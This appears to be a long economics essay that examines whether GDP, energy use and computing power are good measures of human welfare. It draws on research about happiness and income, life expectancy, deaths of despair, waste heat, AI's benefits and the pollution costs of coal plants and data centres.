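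Income growth also understates progress over time. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare on this measure grew by an average of 3.1% a year, while income grew by 2.1%. Over a century, that extra percentage point a year would leave people more than two and a half times as well off as income growth alone would suggest. Longer lives added more than a percentage point a year to welfare growth in every region except sub-Saharan Africa.

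These results assume that everyone has the same preferences, and Jones and Klenow acknowledge in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (2016) that the measure has omissions, including nonfatal illness, pollution, crime and any tendency to judge our own lives by our neighbours'. The measure also puts a strangely low value on life in very poor countries. A 40-year-old's remaining life is worth about 170 years of consumption in the United States but under 13 in Malawi, so an early death in Malawi barely affects the country's score. Jones and Klenow also find this extreme, and when they value lost years at the American rate instead, poor countries score even lower.

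### Longer lives and less poverty

Historians estimate that global life expectancy was about 30 years in 1800 and that more than four in ten children died before age five. Life expectancy is now about 73 years, and fewer than four in a hundred children die before age five. Income per person rose roughly fifteenfold over the same two centuries.

Extreme poverty has fallen as well. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices in each country. About 2.3 billion people did in 1990 and about 800 million in 2025, even though the world's population grew by nearly three billion. China accounts for much of the fall, but the number in sub-Saharan Africa has risen.

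Growth caused most of this fall in poverty. The economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay compared 92 countries over four decades and found that the incomes of the poorest fifth rose, on average, in proportion to everyone else's. Individual countries can depart from that average for a long time, as England did early in its industrial revolution, but no country has escaped mass poverty without economic growth.

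It is much harder to say how much of the gain in health came from growth. In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their national income for each of several decades. In each decade, people in richer countries lived longer, and the curve was steep among poor countries and nearly flat among rich ones. But the curve also moved upwards over time, so people in the 1960s could expect to live longer than people in a country with the same real income in the 1930s. Preston estimated that rising incomes, which move countries along the curve, explained only 10–25% of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed the rest to things that didn't depend on a country's own income, such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides.

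Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers gave income a larger role in their 1996 paper *Wealthier is Healthier*. To rule out the possibility that healthy people simply earn more, they looked at changes in income with outside causes, such as swings in a country's terms of trade. They found that 10% more income reduces infant mortality by about 2–4%, and calculated that more than half a million children died in 1990 alone because of slow growth in the 1980s.

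The two results conflict less than they appear to. If we apply Pritchett and Summers's estimate to a fifteenfold rise in income, child mortality falls from 43% to between 15% and 25%. That would be a large improvement, but the actual figure is below 4%. This calculation is rough because it applies an estimate from a few decades to two centuries, but it suggests that something besides each country's own income caused much of the decline.

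China's life expectancy rose from 35–40 years in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, despite a famine that killed tens of millions. Nearly all of the country's economic boom came later. The government trained village health workers, vaccinated people and expanded schooling while the country was still very poor.

Accelerationists can fairly reply that rich economies paid for most of the laboratories that developed antibiotics and vaccines. Preston's method leaves this out because it measures only the effect of each country's own income, so world growth may have caused far more than 10–25% of the gain. But this is a better argument for science and its spread than for output as a target. Oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of sugar, salts and water for children with diarrhoea, has saved tens of millions of lives and costs a few cents a packet. It adds almost nothing to GDP, so a government that ranked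 projects by their effect on output could easily have passed it over.

### The Easterlin paradox

People who live longer may still be unhappy. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that in surveys, richer people say they are happier than poorer people in the same country do. But Americans as a whole didn't report being any happier than they had in the 1940s, even though they had become much richer.

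Easterlin's main explanation was that people judge their incomes by comparing them with other people's. If you alone get a pay rise, you overtake some of your neighbours and feel better off, but if everybody gets the same rise, your position doesn't change. People may also get used to what they have and come to see former luxuries as the minimum they need.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin in 2008 with surveys from many more countries than he'd had in the 1970s. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied, which wouldn't be so if only relative income mattered, because the average person's relative income is the same in every country. Satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income about as steeply between countries as within them. They also found that satisfaction had risen with growth in a number of countries. Japan had been a favourite example of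 growth without happiness, but the wording of its survey had changed several times, and once they allowed for that, satisfaction had risen during the boom. They agreed that the United States remained an exception.

Easterlin and colleagues answered in 2010 that this confused the short run with the long run. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. In Eastern Europe it collapsed with communism and then climbed back, so a study that starts at the low point will find happiness and income rising together. Easterlin's team looked at periods of at least ten years in 37 countries and found that happiness rose no more in the countries that grew faster. China was again the most dramatic case. Its output per person at least quadrupled between 1990 and 2010, but life satisfaction fell for about a decade and then only partly recovered, perhaps because millions of people lost secure jobs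 and the benefits that came with them.

The main question is whether growth has no long-run effect on satisfaction or only a small one, and the data don't distinguish these well. Stevenson and Wolfers estimate that satisfaction rises by about a third of a standard deviation for each unit of log income. If so, a country that grows at 3% a year for a decade should gain about 0.07 of a standard deviation more than one that grows at 1%, or around a seventh of a point on a ten-point scale. A change in the wording of a question, like the ones in Japan, can easily hide an effect of that size. Easterlin's failure to find a link is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, but neither side has shown that growth makes people in rich countries *much* happier.

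Comparing places within one country avoids some of the problems caused by differences in language and culture. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. They reasoned that people mostly compare themselves with others nearby, so if only relative income mattered, richer counties should be no happier on average than poorer ones. They found that both absolute and relative income reduce negative emotions, but only relative income increases positive ones. If that holds more widely, growth could greatly reduce people's negative emotions without increasing their positive ones.

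### What each doubling of income adds

The best data on day-to-day happiness come from researchers who disagreed about how it relates to income and then settled the disagreement together. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional wellbeing rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* (2021), by the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth, reported no such plateau. A given percentage increase in income went with as large a rise in wellbeing above $80,000 as below it.

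Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a go-between. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) used about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them several times a day to say how they felt at that moment. The researchers sorted people by happiness within each income band and found that Kahneman had been right about the unhappiest 15–20%. In this group, happiness rises quickly with income up to about $100,000 and then almost stops rising. At the 15th percentile, the slope drops from 1.90 below that income to 0.34 above it. For people in the middle the slope stays about the same, and for the happiest 30% it gets steeper. The researchers suggest that money relieves many kinds of misery, but that the misery that remains at high incomes often comes from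 grief, heartbreak or clinical depression.

Kahneman and Deaton missed this because of the questions they used. They asked people whether they had felt happy or sad for much of the previous day, and most people with high incomes gave nearly the best possible answers. The survey could identify miserable people but couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

On average, happiness rises with the *logarithm* of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Going from $15,000 to $30,000 adds about as much as going from $125,000 to $250,000, although the second step takes more than eight times as many dollars. This gives Andreessen some support, since the trend line shows no income at which happiness stops rising with income.

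But the line is also very shallow. The gap in median happiness between households on $15,000 and households on $250,000 is about five points out of 100. Income doubles about four times over that range, so each doubling corresponds to a little over one point. An economy growing at 2% a year takes 35 years to double. Even if growth did for a whole country what higher income seems to do for one household, which Easterlin disputes, Americans would gain about one point in 35 years. Killingsworth and colleagues add that most circumstances have small effects on this sort of measure. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, quadrupling income made about as much difference as a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

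If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, an extra $1,000 does about seventeen times as much for someone on $15,000 as for someone on $250,000, whereas real GDP counts both the same. So the happiness data provide a much stronger argument for growth in Tanzania than in California. However, all of these figures compare different people at one time. Some of the link may exist because cheerful people earn more, and in that case the benefit of extra money is smaller than the figures imply.

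### Why Indonesia scores higher than Sweden

In 2025 a much larger survey produced results that look awkward for growth. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, reported answers from 202,898 people in 22 countries. They averaged twelve questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. A selection of the scores:

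| Country | All twelve questions | Without financial security |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.10 | 8.47 |
| Philippines | 7.71 | 8.11 |
| Nigeria | 7.37 | 7.82 |
| Tanzania | 7.19 | 7.48 |
| United States | 7.11 | 7.18 |
| Sweden | 7.10 | 7.04 |
| United Kingdom | 6.79 | 6.88 |
| Japan | 5.89 | 5.93 |

Tanzania is about level with the United States even when the score includes worries about food, housing and bills. Across all 22 countries, scores fall slightly as GDP per person rises, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. People in richer countries tend to report more financial security but often report less meaning and worse relationships. VanderWeele and colleagues suspect that the decline of religion in rich countries explains much of the pattern, and they don't claim that growth destroys meaning. In their data, people who attend religious services more than once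 a week average 7.67, compared with 6.86 for people who never attend.

VanderWeele's team warns against using the scores to rank countries. Translated questions don't always have the same force, people in different cultures use the ends of a scale differently, and some people answered by phone and others online. One question asks whether you "always act to promote good in all circumstances", and people who have learned to be modest will hesitate to give themselves a ten. Japan also scores low when there are only two possible answers, so a habit of choosing middling numbers doesn't fully explain its low scores.

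A small change in a survey question can affect how much growth appears to benefit people. The World Happiness Report asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible lives. Answers to this question follow GDP per person closely, and Stevenson and Wolfers used them as some of their evidence. But interviews suggest that the ladder makes people think about money and status. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compared the ladder with a plain question about satisfaction with life. In all 22 countries, the plain question had a higher average correlation with the other measures of flourishing.

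They recommend switching to the plain question, which would probably move Indonesia and the Philippines up the world rankings and Sweden down. But their evidence for the money-and-status explanation is mixed. If the ladder mainly measured money, its answers should have matched people's financial worries better than answers to the plain question did, but in 14 of the 22 countries the match was worse. The plain question also came from the same set of twelve questions as most of the items it was tested against, and people tend to answer neighbouring questions alike.

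A more basic problem is that surveys of adults include only people who survived childhood. About one child in ten in Nigeria dies before the age of five, compared with fewer than one in 300 in Sweden, but these deaths don't lower Nigeria's average score for meaning. Jones and Klenow's measure counts the years of life lost. Someone who had to choose where to be born, without knowing who they would be, would have good reason to prefer Sweden despite its lower score for meaning.

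The study follows the same people from year to year, so in time it may show what happens to them as their circumstances change. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes the second wave, which adds mainland China. Researchers re-interviewed 62% of participants overall, but only 23.5% in Hong Kong and 32.4% in Brazil. The average gap between interviews was 417 days, which is too short to test Easterlin's claim about changes over a decade or more.

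### Deaths of despair

Sometimes output rises while a large group of people does worse. In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that death rates among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been climbing since the late 1990s. Those rates had fallen by about 2% a year over the previous two decades, and death rates in other rich countries continued to fall at about that pace. Case and Deaton calculated that if the American decline had continued, there would have been about half a million fewer deaths between 1999 and 2013. US real GDP per person grew by more than a tenth over those years.

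The extra deaths came mostly from drug overdoses, suicide and alcoholic liver disease, which Case and Deaton called "deaths of despair". About 65,000 Americans of all ages died this way in 1995, and 158,000 in 2018. Most of the increase was among people without a university degree. For years, the national average didn't show this increase because of improvements among other Americans, but life expectancy for the whole country fell each year from 2015 to 2017.

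Case and Deaton blame the deaths on a long deterioration in working-class life. Marriage, churches and trade unions weakened as good jobs for people without degrees became scarcer. They also blame the American health system, whose costs make less skilled workers expensive to insure and so discourage firms from hiring them. They don't think low income alone explains the deaths, because black Americans were poorer but at first had no similar rise in deaths, and because the deaths didn't jump in the 2008 recession.

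Other economists put more weight on the drugs themselves. Christopher Ruhm compared American counties and found that worsening economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths. When the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996, five states required doctors to use triplicate forms to prescribe such drugs, and the manufacturer marketed OxyContin less there. Abby Alpert and her colleagues found that overdose deaths grew far more slowly in those states over the next two decades. Despair can't easily explain that difference, since working-class life had also worsened in Illinois and New York, two of the five.

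But the economy seems to have mattered too. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that overdose deaths rose more in counties whose industries faced the most new competition from Chinese imports after 2000. Most economists expect such trade to raise national output, so a source of growth probably did serious harm to some of the people who did not benefit from it. Most likely, the supply of drugs largely determined when and where people died, while lost work and weak communities made some of them more vulnerable.

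Researchers also dispute how much death rates rose. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that the average age within the 45–54 group rose as the baby boomers moved through it, which accounts for part of the increase. And as more Americans went to university, those without degrees became a smaller and more disadvantaged group, so comparing them over time exaggerates how much any given person's prospects worsened. Paul Novosad and his colleagues corrected for this by tracking the least educated tenth of Americans, whatever qualifications they had, and found that death rates still rose sharply among white Americans in that tenth.

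Overdose deaths then fell by about a quarter in 2024. Wages and marriage among people without degrees did not improve similarly, so the fall fits an explanation based on drugs and treatment better than one based on despair. Either way, the earlier rise in deaths was not visible in growth figures, and sales of the painkillers counted towards GDP.

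## Do energy use and computing power track welfare?

Effective accelerationists want energy use and computing power to grow, as well as output. Verdon prefers energy to GDP as a measure. He told Fridman that GDP depends on a currency whose value changes, whereas energy is an objective quantity "that cannot be gamed". Energy also avoids the problem that Trammell found in real GDP, because joules can be added up without comparing the value of food and string quartets.

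### A scale for finding aliens

The Kardashev scale comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev was estimating how much power a distant civilisation could put into a radio transmitter, according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026). He didn't need to consider whether its members had good lives. His Type I civilisation used about 4 trillion watts, roughly Earth's level at the time. Verdon sets Type I far higher, at as much power as the civilisation's planet receives in sunlight.

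In the continuous form of the scale, which appears in *Physical AI* (2026), a civilisation that uses P watts scores

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

so ten times as much power adds 0.1. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, puts world energy use in 2024 at 20.16 trillion watts, which makes K about 0.73. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 8,600 times as much power.

This score is easy to game. Running a heater and an air conditioner in the same room raises it, and replacing a 60-watt bulb with a 9-watt LED that gives the same light lowers it. Gurovich points out that a civilisation that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that uses the same power for sophisticated computing. Verdon is right that energy use is hard to fake, but a government could raise its score by burning more fuel.

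Several people have tried to improve the Kardashev scale. The cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilisations by how small an object they can manipulate. Another proposal, the "cognitive Kardashev scale", multiplies a civilisation's power by the share it devotes to computing and by the number of operations it performs per joule, much like the formula Verdon gave Hsu in 2026. These versions account for waste better, but they still don't measure how well anyone lives.

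We can't tell from sixty years of data whether energy use is growing exponentially or linearly, let alone whether physics requires us to climb the scale. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) presents the climb as "not optional or cultural" but as the thermodynamic path of any long-lived technological civilisation, and extrapolates past growth to predict that we will use as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun by about 2600. But Gurovich fitted the figures for 1965 to 2024 and found that a straight line matches them as well as exponential growth of 2% a year. We would reach that level of power use in about 450 years on the exponential path and about 700,000 years on the straight line.

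### How much energy a good life takes

Andreessen's claim that more energy means better lives is true for people who have very little of it. Electric light, refrigerated vaccines and clean stoves all need energy. Rob Jackson of Stanford University and his colleagues looked for the point where the gains stop in *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), which compared up to 140 countries on nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness and food supply. Eight of the nine improved steeply with energy use and then levelled off between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person a year, five of them by 30. The ninth, air quality, kept improving up to 125 gigajoules.

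Seventy-five gigajoules a year is a steady 2.4 kilowatts, about what an electric kettle draws. In 2018 the average was 79 gigajoules per person worldwide and 284, or 9 kilowatts, in the United States, according to *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (Stanford University, 2022). Jackson's team calculated that if everyone had 79 gigajoules a year and nothing else limited them, the whole world could reach at least 95% of the best performance on every measure.

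"Nothing else held them back" is a large assumption. The team studied the best results that countries achieved at each level of energy use, not the typical ones. Sri Lanka and Cuba, for instance, do unusually well for the energy they use. Vogel (2021), in *Socio-economic conditions for meeting human needs at low energy use*, examined 106 countries to see why some do better than others. Good public services, democracy and more equal incomes were associated with meeting more needs with less energy, but no country met its people's needs at a level of energy use that Vogel considered sustainable.

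Some of Jackson's measures also have to level off, because no country can give electricity or basic sanitation to more than 100% of its people. And the energy figures leave out fuel for international flights and shipping, and the energy used abroad to make a country's imports, so people in some rich countries depend on more energy than their national averages suggest. These points weaken the case for a sharp threshold at 75 gigajoules. But they do little to restore Andreessen's claim at the American level of energy use, because life expectancy and happiness levelled off too, and they have no such fixed limit.

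### Longer lives without much more energy

A comparison between countries can't show what happened as each country's energy use grew. Steinberger, Lamb and Sakai (2020), in *Your money or your life?*, looked at this for 70 countries between 1971 and 2014, when life expectancy rose by almost 14 years on average. They adapted the method that Preston had used for income. They fitted a line relating life expectancy to the logarithm of energy use in 1971 and another in 2014, and then split the gain into two parts:

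gain in life expectancy = shift of the line + average slope × growth in log energy use

Growth in energy use accounts for only 26% of the gain in life expectancy between 1971 and 2014, or between three and four years. The other ten years or so came from a shift in the relationship between energy use and life expectancy. People in 2014 lived much longer than people who had used the same amount of energy in 1971. If people lived longer mainly because they used more energy, growth in energy use should account for most of the gain.

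Steinberger and her colleagues repeated the calculation for other things that grew over the period:

| What grew | Share of the gain in life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Electricity used in homes | 60% |
| Income, adjusted for local prices | 53% |
| Food supply | 45% |
| Income, at market exchange rates | 29% |
| Primary energy | 26% |
| Carbon emissions | 22% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because they overlap. Countries that got more electricity usually got more food as well. Primary energy is energy as it enters the economy, such as coal on its way to a power station. It includes energy lost in conversion and energy used by industry and transport, which may be why its share is so much smaller than that of household electricity.

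Growth in primary energy accounts for 90% of the growth in income at market exchange rates. So the Kardashev scale may be a decent guide to the size of an economy in world markets but a poor guide to how long people live.

But Steinberger and colleagues go too far in saying that a weak link of this kind can disprove causation. Economies that ran on coal and oil developed many of the vaccines and drugs that later saved lives in countries using little energy, and the method counts that benefit as a shift of the line, not as an effect of energy use. The 60% for home electricity may instead overstate the effect of electricity, because a village that gets a power line often gets a road and a clinic at about the same time.

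### What cheap energy might still do

Accelerationists have a good reply. The plateau describes how people use energy now, at present prices and with present machines. Someone who plotted health against firewood use in 1750 might also have found a plateau and concluded that nobody would ever need more energy than it takes to heat a house well. They would not have foreseen refrigerators, X-ray machines and incubators, which use energy to improve health. Trammell makes a similar point about GDP, arguing that comparing existing countries can't show which technology path is better.

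Some promising uses need a lot of energy. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air takes very roughly 6 to 10 gigajoules with current methods, and the average person is responsible for nearly five tonnes a year from fossil fuels. Removing all of that would take about 30 to 50 gigajoules per person a year, or around half of today's average energy use. No country does this yet, so Jackson's figures can't rule out that it would be well worth doing.

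Other uses of energy would help people a great deal but need very little of it. Desalinating seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so supplying someone with 150 litres a day takes a steady 22 watts, about 0.2% of the 9,000 watts the average American uses. American energy use per person has also fallen slightly since the late 1970s, mainly because of greater efficiency, while life expectancy has risen by about five years.

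So the reply supports making energy cheap and plentiful, but not measuring welfare by how much of it people use. Andreessen seems to want something other than high energy use. In his manifesto, on the website of his investment firm a16z, he writes that "the measure of abundance is falling prices". He also endorses the architect Buckminster Fuller's prediction that technology will let us do more with less until "eventually you can do everything with nothing". If Fuller was right, a very successful civilisation might come to use less energy, which would lower its Kardashev score.

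### A thousand times American energy use

Andreessen still sets a target of bringing everyone's energy use to the American level and then multiplying it by 1,000. At 9 kilowatts each, 8.2 billion people would use about 7.4 × 10¹³ watts, nearly four times what the world uses now. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 7.4 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 43% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Nearly all of this energy would end up as heat. A car's engine, its brakes and the air it pushes aside all get warmer, and so does a computer. The heat would be there whatever the fuel, so the fission and fusion plants that Andreessen favours would solve the problem of carbon emissions but not this one. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with a simple balance between the heat a planet receives and the heat it radiates away:

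warming = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre) and A is the 30% of sunlight that the Earth reflects. The power ¼ appears because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Applied to the successive steps of Andreessen's plan, the formula gives:

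| Energy use per person | Waste heat (watts per m²) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Present US level | 0.15 | 0.04°C |
| 10 times US level | 1.5 | 0.4°C |
| 100 times US level | 15 | 4°C |
| 1,000 times US level | 145 | 36°C |

For comparison, today's waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre, and the greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre. Waste heat wouldn't cause much trouble if everyone on Earth used as much energy as an American, or even several times as much. But the full plan would raise the Earth's average temperature to about 51°C, hotter than most summer afternoons in Death Valley. Jackson thinks even the American level of energy use could do serious damage, because of the land and materials needed to supply it.

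The formula understates the warming because it ignores that warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. With the extra 145 watts, the Earth would have to shed about 383 watts per square metre to stop warming. A planet with warm oceans and very humid air can shed only around 300, so the Earth would probably keep heating until its oceans boiled away.

Greater efficiency would only delay the heating caused by energy use. If engineers cut the waste heat from each unit of energy by 90%, an economy whose energy use grew by 1% a year would return to its original level of waste heat in about 230 years. Balbi and Lingam estimate that growth at that rate makes a planet like ours uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

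Solar power adds less heat, since sunlight that lands on a panel would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, but there isn't enough of it. The sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square metre over the globe. Even if panels covered all the land and ocean and no clouds blocked the light, turning a fifth of it into electricity would yield 68 watts per square metre, less than half of what the plan needs.

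Growth on this scale would therefore have to happen mostly off the Earth. This fits Verdon and bayeslord's claim in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that "most free energy lies outwards". Verdon also told Fridman he thought Jeff Bezos's ambition to move industry off the planet was brilliant. But moving growth off the Earth breaks the simple connection between energy and people's lives that Andreessen relies on. Beaming the power down would also heat the Earth, so people who stayed there could gain only from what the distant machines made and sent back. The civilisation's energy use could rise a thousandfold without changing their lives. The machines would perhaps be most likely to send back the results of computation, because a faint radio signal can carry them a long way and would barely warm the Earth.

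### From chips to benefits

Few people want computing power for its own sake. More chips improve people's lives only if they make AI systems more capable and people use those systems and benefit from them.

Bitcoin's computing power can grow enormously without letting its users make more payments. Computers on the network compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the winner adds the next batch of payments. Gurovich puts the network's speed at about 7 million guesses a second in 2009 and 620 billion billion in 2024. But the software makes the puzzle harder as guessing speeds up, so a new batch still goes through only about every ten minutes. The extra computation does make the network much more expensive to attack, which its users value.

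With AI, the link from chips to capability is strong. The evaluator METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. Much of this growth comes from more computing power, but better methods also contribute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. Chip counts leave out these gains, just as the Kardashev scale, which measures energy use, leaves out efficiency gains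 like those from LED bulbs.

It is much less certain that capability turns into things people want. In a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding as it did without AI.

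One likely reason is that writing code is only part of making software. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to try it, and these steps limit output when coding speeds up. Users' time is also limited, so a new app may just take time away from an old one. But counts of releases and downloads miss some benefits. A shopkeeper who gets an AI to write a small program for her own stockroom benefits without releasing anything, and better versions of existing apps may not raise downloads. The true benefit could therefore be well above 30%, but there is no sign that it is close to 180%.

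Education is a fairer test of whether AI improves people's lives, because researchers can measure what students have learned. Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 had very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most.

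In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor added. The gains were small and resembled those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so the computing power behind it had little chance to benefit them, and the study could not show whether the tutor was any good.

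*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, covered 30 instructors at an American university and compared sections of the same course. Access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

Averaging the three results would be a mistake, because Google was testing its own product and the trials differ in the students' ages, the subjects and the results they measured. But in the most successful trial, teachers led the sessions in one of the world's poorest countries, while the worst result came from a university in one of the richest. How people used the tutors, and what they would otherwise have had, probably mattered more than how much computing power the tutors used.

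The best evidence that AI benefits its users comes from asking them how much they would have to be paid to give it up. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on GDP-B, estimated that American users would want $98 on average to go without generative AI for a month. With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion of consumer surplus a year, many times what AI companies earned from Americans in 2024. This fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the value they create.

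The sum is large for such a new product, though it is only about a third of 1% of American GDP. Like the Facebook estimate, it has the weakness that each person decides alone. A student might demand well over $98 to give up a chatbot if her classmates kept theirs, even if the whole class would learn more without chatbots. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that this is plausible. Willingness to pay is good evidence that people find AI useful, but weaker evidence that it leaves them better off.

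Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that this would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and that AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. Slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding growth back, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

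However, the boom would barely change humanity's score on the Kardashev scale. The projected increase is a steady 59 billion watts, about 0.3% of the world's energy use, which would raise the score from 0.7304 to 0.7306. Even if AI transforms people's lives by 2030, for better or worse, the measure that Verdon says nobody can game will hardly have moved. It also doesn't count the harm to people near the new data centres from any pollution the generators emit.

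## Which harms do growth figures miss?

Suppose a factory buys materials for 50 and sells its products for 150, which adds 100 to GDP. Its smoke makes the neighbours ill, and they would need 150 in compensation to be as well off as before, but nobody pays them. GDP has risen, but the country is 50 worse off once we subtract the neighbours' losses. Economists call this damage an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price.

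GDP reflects some externalities. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, imagine a power station whose pollution harms a berry farm. The farmer has fewer berries to sell, so GDP falls by the right amount, although the loss appears under farming instead of power. But if the same pollution gives a retired neighbour a heart attack, the country produces as much as before, so GDP doesn't fall. It may rise, because his hospital treatment counts as output.

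### Coal power

Muller and his colleagues estimated the air-pollution damage from every American industry. One of them was the same Nordhaus whose 2% figure Andreessen relies on. They used a computer model of where pollution travels, how many people breathe it and how many die early as a result. After running the model with the country's actual emissions for 2002, they added one ton of one pollutant at one source and ran it again. The increase in damage across the country gave them a price for that ton. They did this for six pollutants at about 10,000 sources, and then calculated

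an industry's damage = Σ (tons emitted × damage from one more ton)

They found that coal-fired power stations did $53.4 billion of damage a year, or 2.2 times the industry's value added, which is what it contributes to GDP. Early deaths made up 94% of the damage, so the result depends heavily on how many deaths the pollution causes and what value we put on them:

| Assumption | Damage as a multiple of value added |
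|---|---|
| $2 million for a typical worker's life, less for older people | 0.8 |
| $6 million, less for older people (main estimate) | 2.2 |
| $10 million, less for older people | 3.6 |
| $6 million, less for older people, with deadlier particles | 4.8 |
| $6 million at every age | 5.6 |

Coal power did more damage than it added to GDP at every value of life except the lowest. Six other industries, including waste incineration and sewage treatment, also did more damage than they added to GDP.

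Muller and colleagues conclude that America's coal plants were emitting too much in 2002. They calculate that a tighter limit on sulphur dioxide would have avoided about $30 billion of damage a year, while the cost of controlling pollution would have risen only slightly. It doesn't follow that the plants should have closed, because value added leaves out consumer surplus, and households would have paid far more than the going price for electricity.

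When pollution falls, GDP growth can understate how much people gain. If the factory's value added rises from 100 to 103 while its damage falls from 150 to 140, people gain 13, but GDP rises by only 3. Peter Tschofen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the damage from air pollution deaths in the United States fell by about a fifth between 2008 and 2014, even though the economy grew.

### Pollution from data centres

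AI could slow or reverse that progress, because data centres need so much electricity. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimate that pollution from American data centres and the power plants that supply them cost $6.7 billion in 2023, which includes the cost of about 430 early deaths. They expect the cost to be between $11.7 billion and $20.9 billion in 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows.

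Mytton criticized the paper's first version, *The Unpaid Toll*, in *Overestimating data center public health costs*. He thought it assumed that backup diesel generators run for about 36 days a year, which would be a thirtyfold exaggeration. It actually assumed that generators emit 10% of the pollution their permits allow, and the figure in Virginia in 2023 was about 7%. Generators also account for only $0.5 billion of the $6.7 billion. Mytton had a stronger objection to the paper's use of a single forecast of electricity demand, from the consultancy McKinsey, without justification. The current version uses a range from a government laboratory.

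In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) applied his earlier method to about 2,800 data centres and found $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. About 80% of that came from greenhouse gases, which Han and colleagues leave out. For air pollution alone, Muller's figure is $4.6 billion, or $18 per megawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about $38 in Han's study. Han's team count illness as well as death. Their model also uses emissions projections based on the regulations of May 2018, so their figure may be too high for today's grid.

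Both studies' estimates could also be too low when applied to growth in AI. They assume that data centres' electricity has the average emissions of the regional grid, which includes nuclear and hydroelectric plants that would run anyway. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, argue that extra demand should be judged by the emissions of the plants that meet it, and in the United States these mostly burn gas or coal.

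Muller's total for the damage is about 5% of what the data-processing industry adds to GDP, a far lower share than for coal power in 2002. He attributes roughly $3.7 billion of the damage to AI. If AI raised American GDP by just 0.5%, that damage would be 2.4% of the gain. This is a good reason not to abandon AI because of its pollution, but it doesn't justify leaving the pollution unchecked, since the people who breathe it may get little of the gain.

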